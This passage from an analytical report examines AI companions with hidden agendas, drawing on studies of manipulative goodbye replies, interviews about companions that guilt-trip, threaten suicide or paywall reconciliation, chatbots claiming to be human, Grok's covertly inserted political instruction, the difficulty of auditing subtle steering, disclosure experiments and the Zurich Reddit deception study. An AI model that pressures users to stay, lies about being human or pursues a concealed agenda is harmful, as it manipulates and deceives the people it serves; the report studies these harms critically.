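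SnehAI recognised what a user seemed to be asking and responded with content that experts had approved beforehand, a safeguard that most newer companions lack.

### Later chatbots with measured outcomes

A few later projects measured more than usage. *Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights* (Uzoma, Chukwuedo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Kenyan chatbot that took a "pleasure-oriented" approach to sexual health. After using it, young adults reported being significantly more confident about discussing contraception and their sexual feelings.

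Another chatbot in the review, tested in clinics and community settings, answered 1,749 questions from 425 people over nine months, and about 10% of those people then booked a clinic appointment. Bookings are better evidence than feelings of confidence, but the pilot was not a randomized trial, so it can't show how many of those roughly 40 people would have booked anyway.

Uzoma and colleagues conclude that there are still few controlled trials with behavioural or clinical outcomes. None of these chatbots has been tested in a trial like that of *MTV Shuga*, which included laboratory tests for infection, and people mostly consulted them briefly. There is still no good evidence on how a charity's companion would affect someone like Sam over a year of evening conversations.

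### How companions respond to a goodbye

Commercial companions have a simpler aim, keeping people talking, which is easier to measure. This is also an embedded agenda if the operator wants more of a user's time than the user means to give. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues looked for it at the moment users try to leave. In the data they examined, between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye before closing the app, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). De Freitas points out that a goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to leave.

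The researchers chatted briefly with six companion apps and sent each one 200 goodbyes. They counted a reply as emotionally manipulative if it used any of six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

| App | Manipulative replies |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
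| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. The summary in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) gives the figure as "over one-third". All of these are averages across apps rather than users, so PolyBuzz counts as much as Replika regardless of how many people use each. They do not mean that apps respond manipulatively to a third of real goodbyes.

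The researchers wrote the goodbyes themselves and sent them after only four exchanges, mostly from new accounts or in new chats, so the results show how the apps treat a near-stranger by default. On three of the apps they talked to popular characters, so some of the clinginess may come from the character rather than the company's instructions. Still, the differences between apps are too large to be due to chance, and Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave without pressing them to stay.

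### What the pleas achieve

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the same exchanges, or a neutral one, on an imaginary app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table comes from that experiment.

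| Reply to the goodbye | Time people stayed | Further messages sent | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
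| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The headline claim that they raise engagement "up to 14-fold" refers to the number of messages, and the baseline was close to zero. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds and a little over three messages. The participants said goodbye only because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no particular reason to leave. The tactics might work less well on people who have one.

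When the chatbot hinted at one more thing, curiosity kept people chatting. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why they sent more messages after each tactic, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with a short burst of complaints. Guilt explained neither, which is unsurprising because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Many people were polite. Of those who replied to the emotional plea, 54% did so courteously, and one participant offered to return after eight in the evening even though the chatbot had just "grabbed" them by the arm.

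The emotional plea kept people chatting for less extra time than any other tactic and made them much more eager to quit. The hint kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their wish to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Based on these results, an operator interested only in profit would drop the plea and keep the hint. Public criticism of the most obvious tactics could also push companies towards methods that users mind less and outsiders find harder to object to.

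There is some protection in noticing. HBS AI Institute's summary adds that curiosity keeps people less when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

Soap operas have always used cliffhangers to keep viewers curious. If Sam says goodnight and his companion mentions that Ray has found something in the boiler room, it is using the same technique. But the companion does this after Sam has decided to stop, and he can get the answer immediately if he changes his mind, whereas television viewers have to wait for the next episode.

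### Sixteen romances

A 15-minute chat can't show how pleading affects someone who has been attached to a companion for months. Such attachments are not rare on at least some apps. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in such a relationship. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation. Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

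These people did describe a sense of obligation. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. After a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion told him it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was wrong. A woman who had decided to delete her app after an exam began to doubt her decision during the farewell conversation. Guilt may take longer to develop than the study by De Freitas and colleagues allowed.

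Some of the behaviour was much worse. One companion objected to the dress a woman planned to wear to a party, and when she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the experience frightened her enough to put her off trying another companion. Two women said their companions kept making conversations sexual after being asked to stop.

Only one of the cases leads directly to money. A woman's AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call designs like this "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that exploit the impulse to build and tend relationships so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own.

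Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows more clearly that companions hold onto users than that companies designed them to do so. Another user had written the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. A language model trained on many novels might produce a jealous lover without anybody at the company wanting one. The paywall could likewise result from an ordinary daily limit and a quarrelsome character. Leaving the behaviour in place would be reckless even if the company had not planned it. Only the company's instructions, training methods or internal discussions could show whether it had.

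A sample of sixteen people, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships with companions, can't show how common these experiences are. Several valued the relationships. One man thought his companion was worth $40 because it helped with his mental health. One woman's companion encouraged her to go out and meet people, though it added that she would always have it.

Companies do not usually accept responsibility for how users' relationships with companion chatbots turn out. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, finds that the apps' terms make users responsible for safety, while the business model compels long, frequent and intimate use.

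### "Fully flesh and blood"

Some of the companions in Chen and Hiniker's study insisted that they were real. One told a woman that its existence "was simply the truth". Another recommended a restaurant near where its user was travelling and said it had eaten there on a business trip. The user knew the trip was made up, so the story did not mislead her about what the companion was, but she felt less lonely.

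It is more serious for a chatbot to claim to be human when someone asks. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked chatbots on several services whether they were human. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI said he was "quite human", and a time traveller on Kindroid said she was human, "mostly". A character on the companion app Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood" and asked whether Phillips had been talking to "some sketchy characters", while another on the same app admitted that it was "not quite human". A Nomi character firmly claimed to be human, but when pressed could not say whether it was an AI. Pi, a general conversational assistant, said plainly that it was an AI.

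Hardly anybody will believe they are talking to Oscar Wilde, and a user who picked him may want him to stay in character. The Nastia character is harder to defend because nothing in its answer signals a game, and it treats the user's suspicion as a joke. If Sam asks Dot whether she is human, he could be asking the night porter she plays or the software. If it's unclear which he means, the companion ought to step out of the story for a sentence.

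A few screenshots can show that this happens but not how often. The benchmark *RealityTest* (2026) measures the frequency by asking models questions written by real people, in realistic scenarios, in text and speech and in several languages. Scoring the answers takes some judgement. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) counts a denial of human experience as disclosure, even if the chatbot stays in character. By that standard Nastia's second character probably passes, but it is unclear whether the one on Nomi does. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested current text and voice systems. It argues that a model should state what it is whenever a user asks directly, but finds that making it do so reliably in every context is still technically difficult.

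These answers also bear on hidden agendas, because if a companion will claim to be made of flesh and blood, its denial that it has an interest in promoting beer is very weak evidence.

### An agenda that everyone noticed

The clearest case of a political agenda in a deployed chatbot lasted about a day. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, describe a user who asked how often the HBO streaming service had changed its name. Grok answered, then added a paragraph on attacks on South African farmers. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck got a similar reply after posting a photograph from a dog show and asking, "is this true?"

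xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, as Newsday (2025) reported. The explanation came nearly two days after the change. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop staff from altering them without review. It had blamed an employee for a change in February too, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

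Grok told Nolan and Smith that its creators had directed it to accept the genocide narrative as real. xAI's statement confirms that there was an instruction, but not that this was its wording. In its HBO reply, Grok had in fact expressed scepticism about both sides and cited courts that rejected the narrative. A chatbot can invent a plausible history of its own behaviour, so asking it about an agenda is a poor way to find out what the agenda was, even after it has been exposed.

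People caught this agenda because Grok's replies were irrelevant, nearly identical, and public, so users could compare them. Golbeck thought somebody had "made a mistake" that caused the answer to come up much more often than intended. If so, a version that worked as intended would have mentioned South Africa only to people who were already discussing it, and might never have caused a scandal. In a private companion, even the faulty version could have lasted longer, because each user would have seen only one odd reply.

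### How a subtle agenda could escape

Audits are good at finding a behaviour that is common and easy to recognise. With 200 goodbyes per app, De Freitas and colleagues could easily tell 59% from zero. A subtle agenda might instead raise the share of conversations that favour one brand of beer from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, an auditor would need about

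n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. That comes to about 3,800 conversations with Sam's companion and as many with a neutral version of it. The auditor would also have to guess that the agenda concerned beer. And if the companion worked by saying little about rival brands, as the bookselling chatbots did with unsponsored novels, there would be no sentence to count.

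Finding a neutral version to compare against is also a problem. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which develops a method for auditing models for ideological steering, used Grok 4's original instructions as its neutral baseline. Nobody outside the drinks company has an equivalent baseline for Sam's companion.

Starting with new accounts, as De Freitas and colleagues did, also hides any behavior that depends on memory. It was the right choice for measuring how apps behave by default, but a test conversation that ends after five messages would never reveal an agenda that begins in the third month or applies only to users who have mentioned drinking.

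Diaries and interviews can cover the third month, but they record only what people noticed. Chen and Hiniker's participants remembered jealousy, begging and threats because these were upsetting. Sam is unlikely to tell an interviewer about the evening when Ray happened to drink a particular lager. One participant in the study offered a complete chat history. If a few hundred users of the same companion did the same, researchers could look for a brand or an opinion that recurred in stories that were supposed to be different.

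The operator has logs of everything the companion wrote and knows what instructions and rewards shaped it, so it could easily find a subtle agenda. But it also has the most reason to keep quiet about one. Publishing the instructions, as xAI promised to do, would expose an agenda written in them, but not one the model had learned from being rewarded whenever a user bought a particular beer.

The logs can also pass to another company. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Phillips warns that its vast collection of intimate conversations may be sold or licensed. A buyer that also kept the characters running could give them a new aim while users went on talking to them as old friends.

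## Tests of disclosure and consent

If a company bought Character.AI's characters and gave them a new aim, it could tell users about that aim or tell them only that the characters are machines. In experiments, telling people that the source is an AI has usually made little difference to how far their opinions move, while telling them about its agenda has often reduced the movement by a quarter to a half.

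### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. In the study, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for the policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out a disclosure effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

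Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but it gave them no new information. Even in the group without a label, at least 98% said they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

A label might matter more if people could easily mistake the machine for a person. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the effects with the AI label and with no label differed by about a tenth of a point.

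Conversations have given similar results. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on immigration with 5,198 people, comparing a chatbot that said it was an AI with one that claimed to be human. The two were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people debate a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief with a chatbot introduced as either an AI or an "expert". Belief fell by about the same amount either way, though only 45% of the people with an "expert" clearly wrote about it as a human afterwards.

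*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) is an important exception. It reports a very similar experiment on conspiracy theories about COVID-19, with 554 people who had negative views of the vaccine. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they knew they were debating an AI and by 13 when they thought they were debating a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They also saw the supposed human as more neutral than the declared AI.

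That gap may be an overestimate. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left more trusting participants in the group told it was human. The chatbot also wrote in a blunt, human style under both labels, which may have seemed odd from an AI. But most people care more about their health than about the policies in the other experiments, and Sam's drinking affects his health. If he asks Dot whether she is human and she says yes, the lie could well make her advice more persuasive.

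Older findings are mixed. The 2024 literature survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But an argument can change people's minds even when they rate it as unpersuasive.

Knowing that a partner is an AI doesn't prevent attachment either. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students spent 15 minutes exchanging increasingly personal answers with a partner whose replies the researchers had prepared. Students who thought the partner was an AI felt less close to it afterward than those who thought it was human, by about 0.25 SD, and wrote shorter answers. Even so, they felt considerably closer to the supposed AI after the 15 minutes than before.

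An AI label can also reassure people. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments in which people were more willing to hear an argument against their own position if they thought it came from an AI, partly because they assumed that an AI has no intention of persuading anyone. That assumption is false for a companion with an embedded agenda, so a drinks company that reminds Sam every evening that Dot is only software may be making him less wary.

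### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Psychologists have studied warnings about persuasion since the early 1960s and have found that people generally resist a message more if they know beforehand that it is meant to change their minds. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment got such a warning. They saw the same AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the policy it would argue for and were to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, half as much as in the other groups.

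People in this group wrote slightly more messages than those who received no disclosure, argued back more, and were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. They weren't noticeably angrier. This is roughly what one would hope to see if people were using the disclosure to judge the argument.

The disclosure told participants, among other things, that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, though, and that might make anyone suspicious. A charity that was open with Sam would have no such order to disclose, so he might resist its companion less than the participants resisted theirs.

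A much vaguer warning can work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). The reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots had not changed people's views much to begin with. Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

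In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, which was not a significant difference. The added detail may have mattered little because these chatbots openly argued about a single political question, so their direction must have been obvious within a message or two. Details could matter more in a serial about a hotel, where the direction would be much less obvious. A general warning also does not tell Sam who is paying, which he would need to know to tell version B of his serial from version D.

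Warnings can also make people resist the truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. They corrected their views 28% less than people who saw no message. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% of those who saw no message gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

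These participants also argued more, but they were defending a mistake. A smaller effect after a warning therefore does not prove that the warning improved anyone's judgement.

### Labels that change little

Sponsorship labels have reduced chatbots' influence less than political warnings have. In the bookselling experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots promoted randomly chosen books. One group learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those whose chatbot promoted books just as hard without a label. The difference is not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a reduction of about 12 percentage points.

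The labelled chatbot also did much better than the one instructed to hide its promotion, which got 40.7% of readers to choose a sponsored book. Concealment made the chatbot promote the books less strongly, and this reduced sales more than the label did. The readers had little at stake, but if the result holds for beer, the drinks company might sell more through an enthusiastic companion with the company's logo on the screen than through a discreet one.

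*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that should most worry people who want to protect companion users. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Throughout the conversation, some people saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. For others, the banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version also warned that this harms people's relationships and wellbeing.

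The stronger banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 SD and made them see it as less objective. But they were still about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warning changed people's considered opinion of the chatbot, but that its influence came through the feeling of being understood.

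That explanation is plausible but untested, and the confidence intervals do not rule out a small benefit, up to about 0.2 SD on how right people thought they were. The banner also said only that the chatbot "may" agree with people who were wrong, and readers could easily assume it didn't apply to them. A companion could give a more personal warning, such as "I've taken your side in every argument you have told me about this month."

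None of these experiments tested a warning about a story. The nearest evidence is still the popularity of *Hum Log*, including its epilogues. Disclosure might not spoil Sam's serial, because he is following it to find out what happens to Ray. But he might enjoy it a little less once he knows why the story has Col unable to sleep.

### Does disclosure destroy the effect?

Operators sometimes say that they can't reveal an aim because doing so would ruin the effect. The experiments allow a rough check, using

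share remaining = effect with disclosure ÷ effect without disclosure

For the books, the effect is the increase over the 26.8% who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot described every book neutrally.

| What people learned | Experiment | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 100% |
| The chatbot will promote some books, which carry labels | Salvi and colleagues | 83% (the loss is not significant) |
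| ChatGPT is biased against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 72% |
| Chatbots can have instructions to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 54% |
| This chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to hide the aim | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 50% |

At least half of the effect remained after disclosure in each of these cases. An operator that wants secrecy has trouble justifying it, because it had no need to hide any influence that survives disclosure, and any influence that disappears depended on people not knowing something they would have taken into account.

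Suppose the charity's secret serial gets Sam to drink one fewer beer a week, and an open one would cut half a beer. The charity can defend its secrecy only by pointing to the extra half a beer, which Sam would have resisted if he had known what the charity was doing. On this argument, version C gains very little that the charity has a right to.

The argument is good, but it does not settle every case. People sometimes resist for bad reasons, as those who clung to their economic misconceptions did. Sam may dismiss an accurate scene about alcohol and sleep because a charity once annoyed him in the street. In that case, secrecy would have brought him closer to the truth. But the charity could address his suspicion without deceiving him, by showing him its evidence or letting him ask a doctor. It is also a poor judge of which of his objections are bad, because it wants him to have none.

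Influence also isn't fair just because it still works after disclosure. The labelled chatbot could still talk down rival books, and the flattering one still left people convinced that they had been right. A companion that sulks can still pressure Sam after disclosing its agenda.

These percentages are averages from conversations that mostly lasted a few minutes, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges before anyone could move on. In real life, some people would read the disclosure and close the app, which would reduce the effect further. Others would stop noticing the disclosure after seeing it many times. Nobody has measured which would matter more over a year with a companion.

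### What honesty costs the operator

Even if a disclosed agenda still works, people may think worse of whoever is behind it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons imagined that a campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about, on which it disagreed with them. The researchers varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether a person or a chatbot would talk to them. The table shows the effect of each on seven-point scales.

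| Judgement | Persuading rather than informing (US / UK) | Chatbot rather than person (US / UK) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

People felt that persuasion threatened their freedom much more than the use of a machine did, but they found the two about equally unacceptable. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected a chatbot that tries to persuade to have a larger negative effect than persuasion and machine use added together. They found no such extra effect, and in Britain some of the combined effects were smaller than the sum.

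People were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the person. Disapproving of a practice evidently doesn't stop people from taking part in it, so an operator can't take a large number of users as a sign of approval.

The scenario may exaggerate people's dislike of an agenda, since it involved politics and an opponent. A health charity that offers a funny serial would probably be received more warmly. But the pattern also appeared after real conversations. In the experiment with the 60 policies, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable than did people who saw only the AI label, and they wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

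This gives operators an incentive to hide their aims. A charity that tells Sam about its aim loses influence and goodwill straight away, while one that keeps quiet loses them only if somebody finds out. Outsiders would struggle to find out, for the same reasons that a subtle agenda is so hard to audit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that the value of a disclosure depends on what the operator chooses to report. They argue that disclosure should be binding and open to audit, and this would also reduce the honest charity's disadvantage.

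People's ratings of a practice do not determine whether it is legitimate. They might accept something harmful because it is familiar, or object to something harmless because it is new. But when people object to being persuaded without their agreement, the obvious remedy is to ask for their agreement first.

### Agreeing once and agreeing again

Disclosure tells Sam about an aim, and consent lets him refuse it. Most apps ask for consent once, on the first day, through terms that hardly anyone reads. Suppose Sam's terms stated that characters "may feature content from partners". He would have agreed to this before he met Dot, before he told her about his sleep, and perhaps before the drinks company was a partner. His agreement can hardly count as consent to a year of scenes about lager.

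Specific consent would cover the aim, who chose it, who pays, and what the companion may use to pursue it. Sam might accept stories about drinking less but not want Dot to mention his phone calls with his brother. People can agree to some concealment, such as not knowing which scene will contain the lesson, as long as they know roughly what kind of concealment to expect and can end it.

Repeated consent matters because the companion Sam agreed to can change. A new sponsor or aim should always prompt a new request for consent, and the companion also changes gradually as it remembers more each month. But asking every evening would soon train him to tap "yes" without reading, much as people do with cookie notices. A reasonable compromise, though no experiment has tested it, would be to ask at the start, whenever the aim or sponsor changes, and perhaps between one series of the serial and the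 next.

Any operator that asks for consent should also check that the user has understood. In the bookselling experiment, even people who had read the warning and seen the labels mostly failed to identify which books the chatbot had favoured, with an average score of 35%. When Salvi and colleagues explained the sponsorship afterwards, these people were about as likely to change their minds and give up their book as people whose chatbot had promoted books without labels. Some of them apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. To check understanding, a companion could ask Sam to say in his own words what the charity wants from him.

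### Consent after attachment

Timing affects how free a choice is. On the first evening, Sam can refuse the charity's aim and lose only an app. After a year, refusing might mean losing Dot, Ray and someone to talk to at eleven at night. His "yes" means much less then, because he would be agreeing partly to avoid being left alone.

Kleinert and colleagues found that some closeness can form within 15 minutes, so an operator should explain its aim before the first episode. If it asked for consent only after a free month, more people would agree because they had grown attached to the companion, which is the wrong reason to consent.

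If an operator later changes its companion's aim, the fairest arrangement is to let users refuse the new aim and keep the old companion. Sam could refuse to have the drinks company's beer in the story, and Dot would still be there the next evening with her memory intact. The company, or a charity, might reasonably object that nobody will fund a companion without getting anything for it. Neither has a duty to entertain Sam for free forever, and an operator can fairly make its aim a condition of the service at the start.

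It is much less fair to impose that condition after encouraging him to depend on the character. The operator could at least offer a version without the agenda at a normal price, give him several months' notice, or let him take the character's description and his conversation history to another service, though the copy might not feel like Dot.

Users also have to be able to leave without emotional pressure from the character. If Dot begs Sam to stay whenever he opens the settings page, his continued use is weak evidence that he still agrees. The control for switching off an agenda should therefore be somewhere the character can't comment on it.

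### Children and teenagers

Most of the experiments described here involved only adults, and none tested children, so it isn't known whether disclosing an agenda helps a child. A ten-year-old may understand the sentence "this fox wants you to eat more vegetables" without realizing that the fox still has that goal when the two of them are talking about something sad. Using the same fox to advertise cereal would exploit trust that the child can't yet examine.

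A parent can consent for a young child, but the parent learns only the companion's aim, not what it says to the child. Some parents will also have their own agenda. A father might ask the companion to steer his son away from a friend the father dislikes, and his consent would then authorise the influence that the boy needs protection from.

Requiring a parent's permission can keep teenagers from using a chatbot meant to help them. Some of the young people who wrote to Dr Sneha about contraception would probably not have asked their parents first. For them, a chatbot with a public health aim, expert-approved content and a plain statement of who runs it seems better than one with a secret agenda or one they can't use without permission. A commercial agenda is harder to justify. A fifteen-year-old's tap on "I agree" is too weak a basis for letting a company that profits from her choices influence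 them through a chatbot she sees as a friend.

### The Reddit experiment

In April 2025 the moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview told its users that AI had written some of the comments they had been arguing with. Researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 such comments over about four months without telling anyone. Users of the forum post an opinion and invite others to change it, and they publicly award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds, which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion.

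Some of the AI accounts claimed an identity that would give their arguments weight. One wrote as a male victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first estimated the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to that user. A draft paper reported that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones.

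The researchers argued that the secrecy was necessary because people behave differently when they know an AI is taking part, and because society needs to know what a malicious operator could do before one does it. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, and had told the moderators about the study once it was over. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments but thought the importance of the subject justified it.

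The moderators replied that users had not volunteered for an experiment, and that other researchers had studied persuasion with material from the same forum without manipulating anyone there. They objected especially to the invented victims and the profiling. A university ethics committee had given the researchers nonbinding advice to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and at first saw no reason to stop publication, because it considered the risks small. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

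Users of r/changemyview had asked to have their minds changed, so they knew that whoever replied was trying to persuade them, but they did not know that they were talking to a machine. This is almost the reverse of Sam's case, since he knows that he is talking to a machine but doesn't know its agenda. The forum's users had agreed to be persuaded on the understanding that they would hear from people telling the truth about their lives.

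The researchers' defence has the same problem as the charity's. Most experiments on AI labels suggest that a label would have changed the results very little. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), for example, a bot that joined group discussions had much the same effect on the number of arguments people put forward whether or not it was labelled as AI. If that is also true of Reddit, the researchers could have disclosed that the accounts were AI and learned nearly as much. If it isn't, and the comments worked because people believed a rape victim had written them, then the results depended on a lie that the forum's rules were meant to prevent.

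A fair reply is that nobody could be sure beforehand which it would be, and that the researchers wanted to measure how undisclosed AI accounts performed. They couldn't have done that with labelled accounts, partly because many users would have ignored them.

But it was possible to study deception with people who had agreed to it. Ballot and colleagues also passed off an AI as a human, on a sensitive subject, but they recruited only people who had said they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. They told the model to admit to being an AI if anyone asked, and afterwards they explained everything and let people withdraw their data. Their study was less realistic as a result, since participants knew they were in a study and dozens recognized the AI. The Zurich researchers avoided this loss of realism by experimenting on forum users without their consent.

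Withdrawing the data would not have been a complete remedy on Reddit. Someone who had changed their mind about sexual violence after reading a victim's account would still have to work out, alone and months later, how much of the argument held up now that they knew the victim was invented.

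## What laws and developers' own rules require

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, includes a new duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine, but it exempts systems that researchers develop and run solely for science. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human. The Zurich researchers broke a forum's rules, but a team that hid its AI in the same way today might comply with this disclosure duty. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply, and ordinary companion apps are not exempt.

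Current rules for AI companions, and those due to take effect in 2027, deal at length with the companion's identity, its techniques and the harm it does. Hardly any of them require an operator to tell adults about the companion's agenda, meaning what it is trying to change.

### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it into four conditions, all of which must be met:

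1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

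Any companion on the market meets the first condition. The second is broader than it looks. The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques, but the Commission counts a technique as manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. A person may notice the attempt and still be unable to resist it, so an open guilt trip could qualify. No human has to intend the manipulation, either. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. A charity's companion that had learned to sulk could therefore meet the second condition, unless the behaviour was incidental and the charity had taken suitable precautions.

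The third condition comes closest to covering a hidden agenda. In the Commission's view, people making an informed decision need to know, among other things, how the AI system may affect their behaviour, and Sam can't know this if nobody has told him the purpose of his serial. But the impairment has to be substantial, and an operator could cite average effects of 0.1 or 0.2 SD to argue that its influence is minor. Regulators would normally consider the effect on an average member of the audience, though they can consider the effect on a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised.

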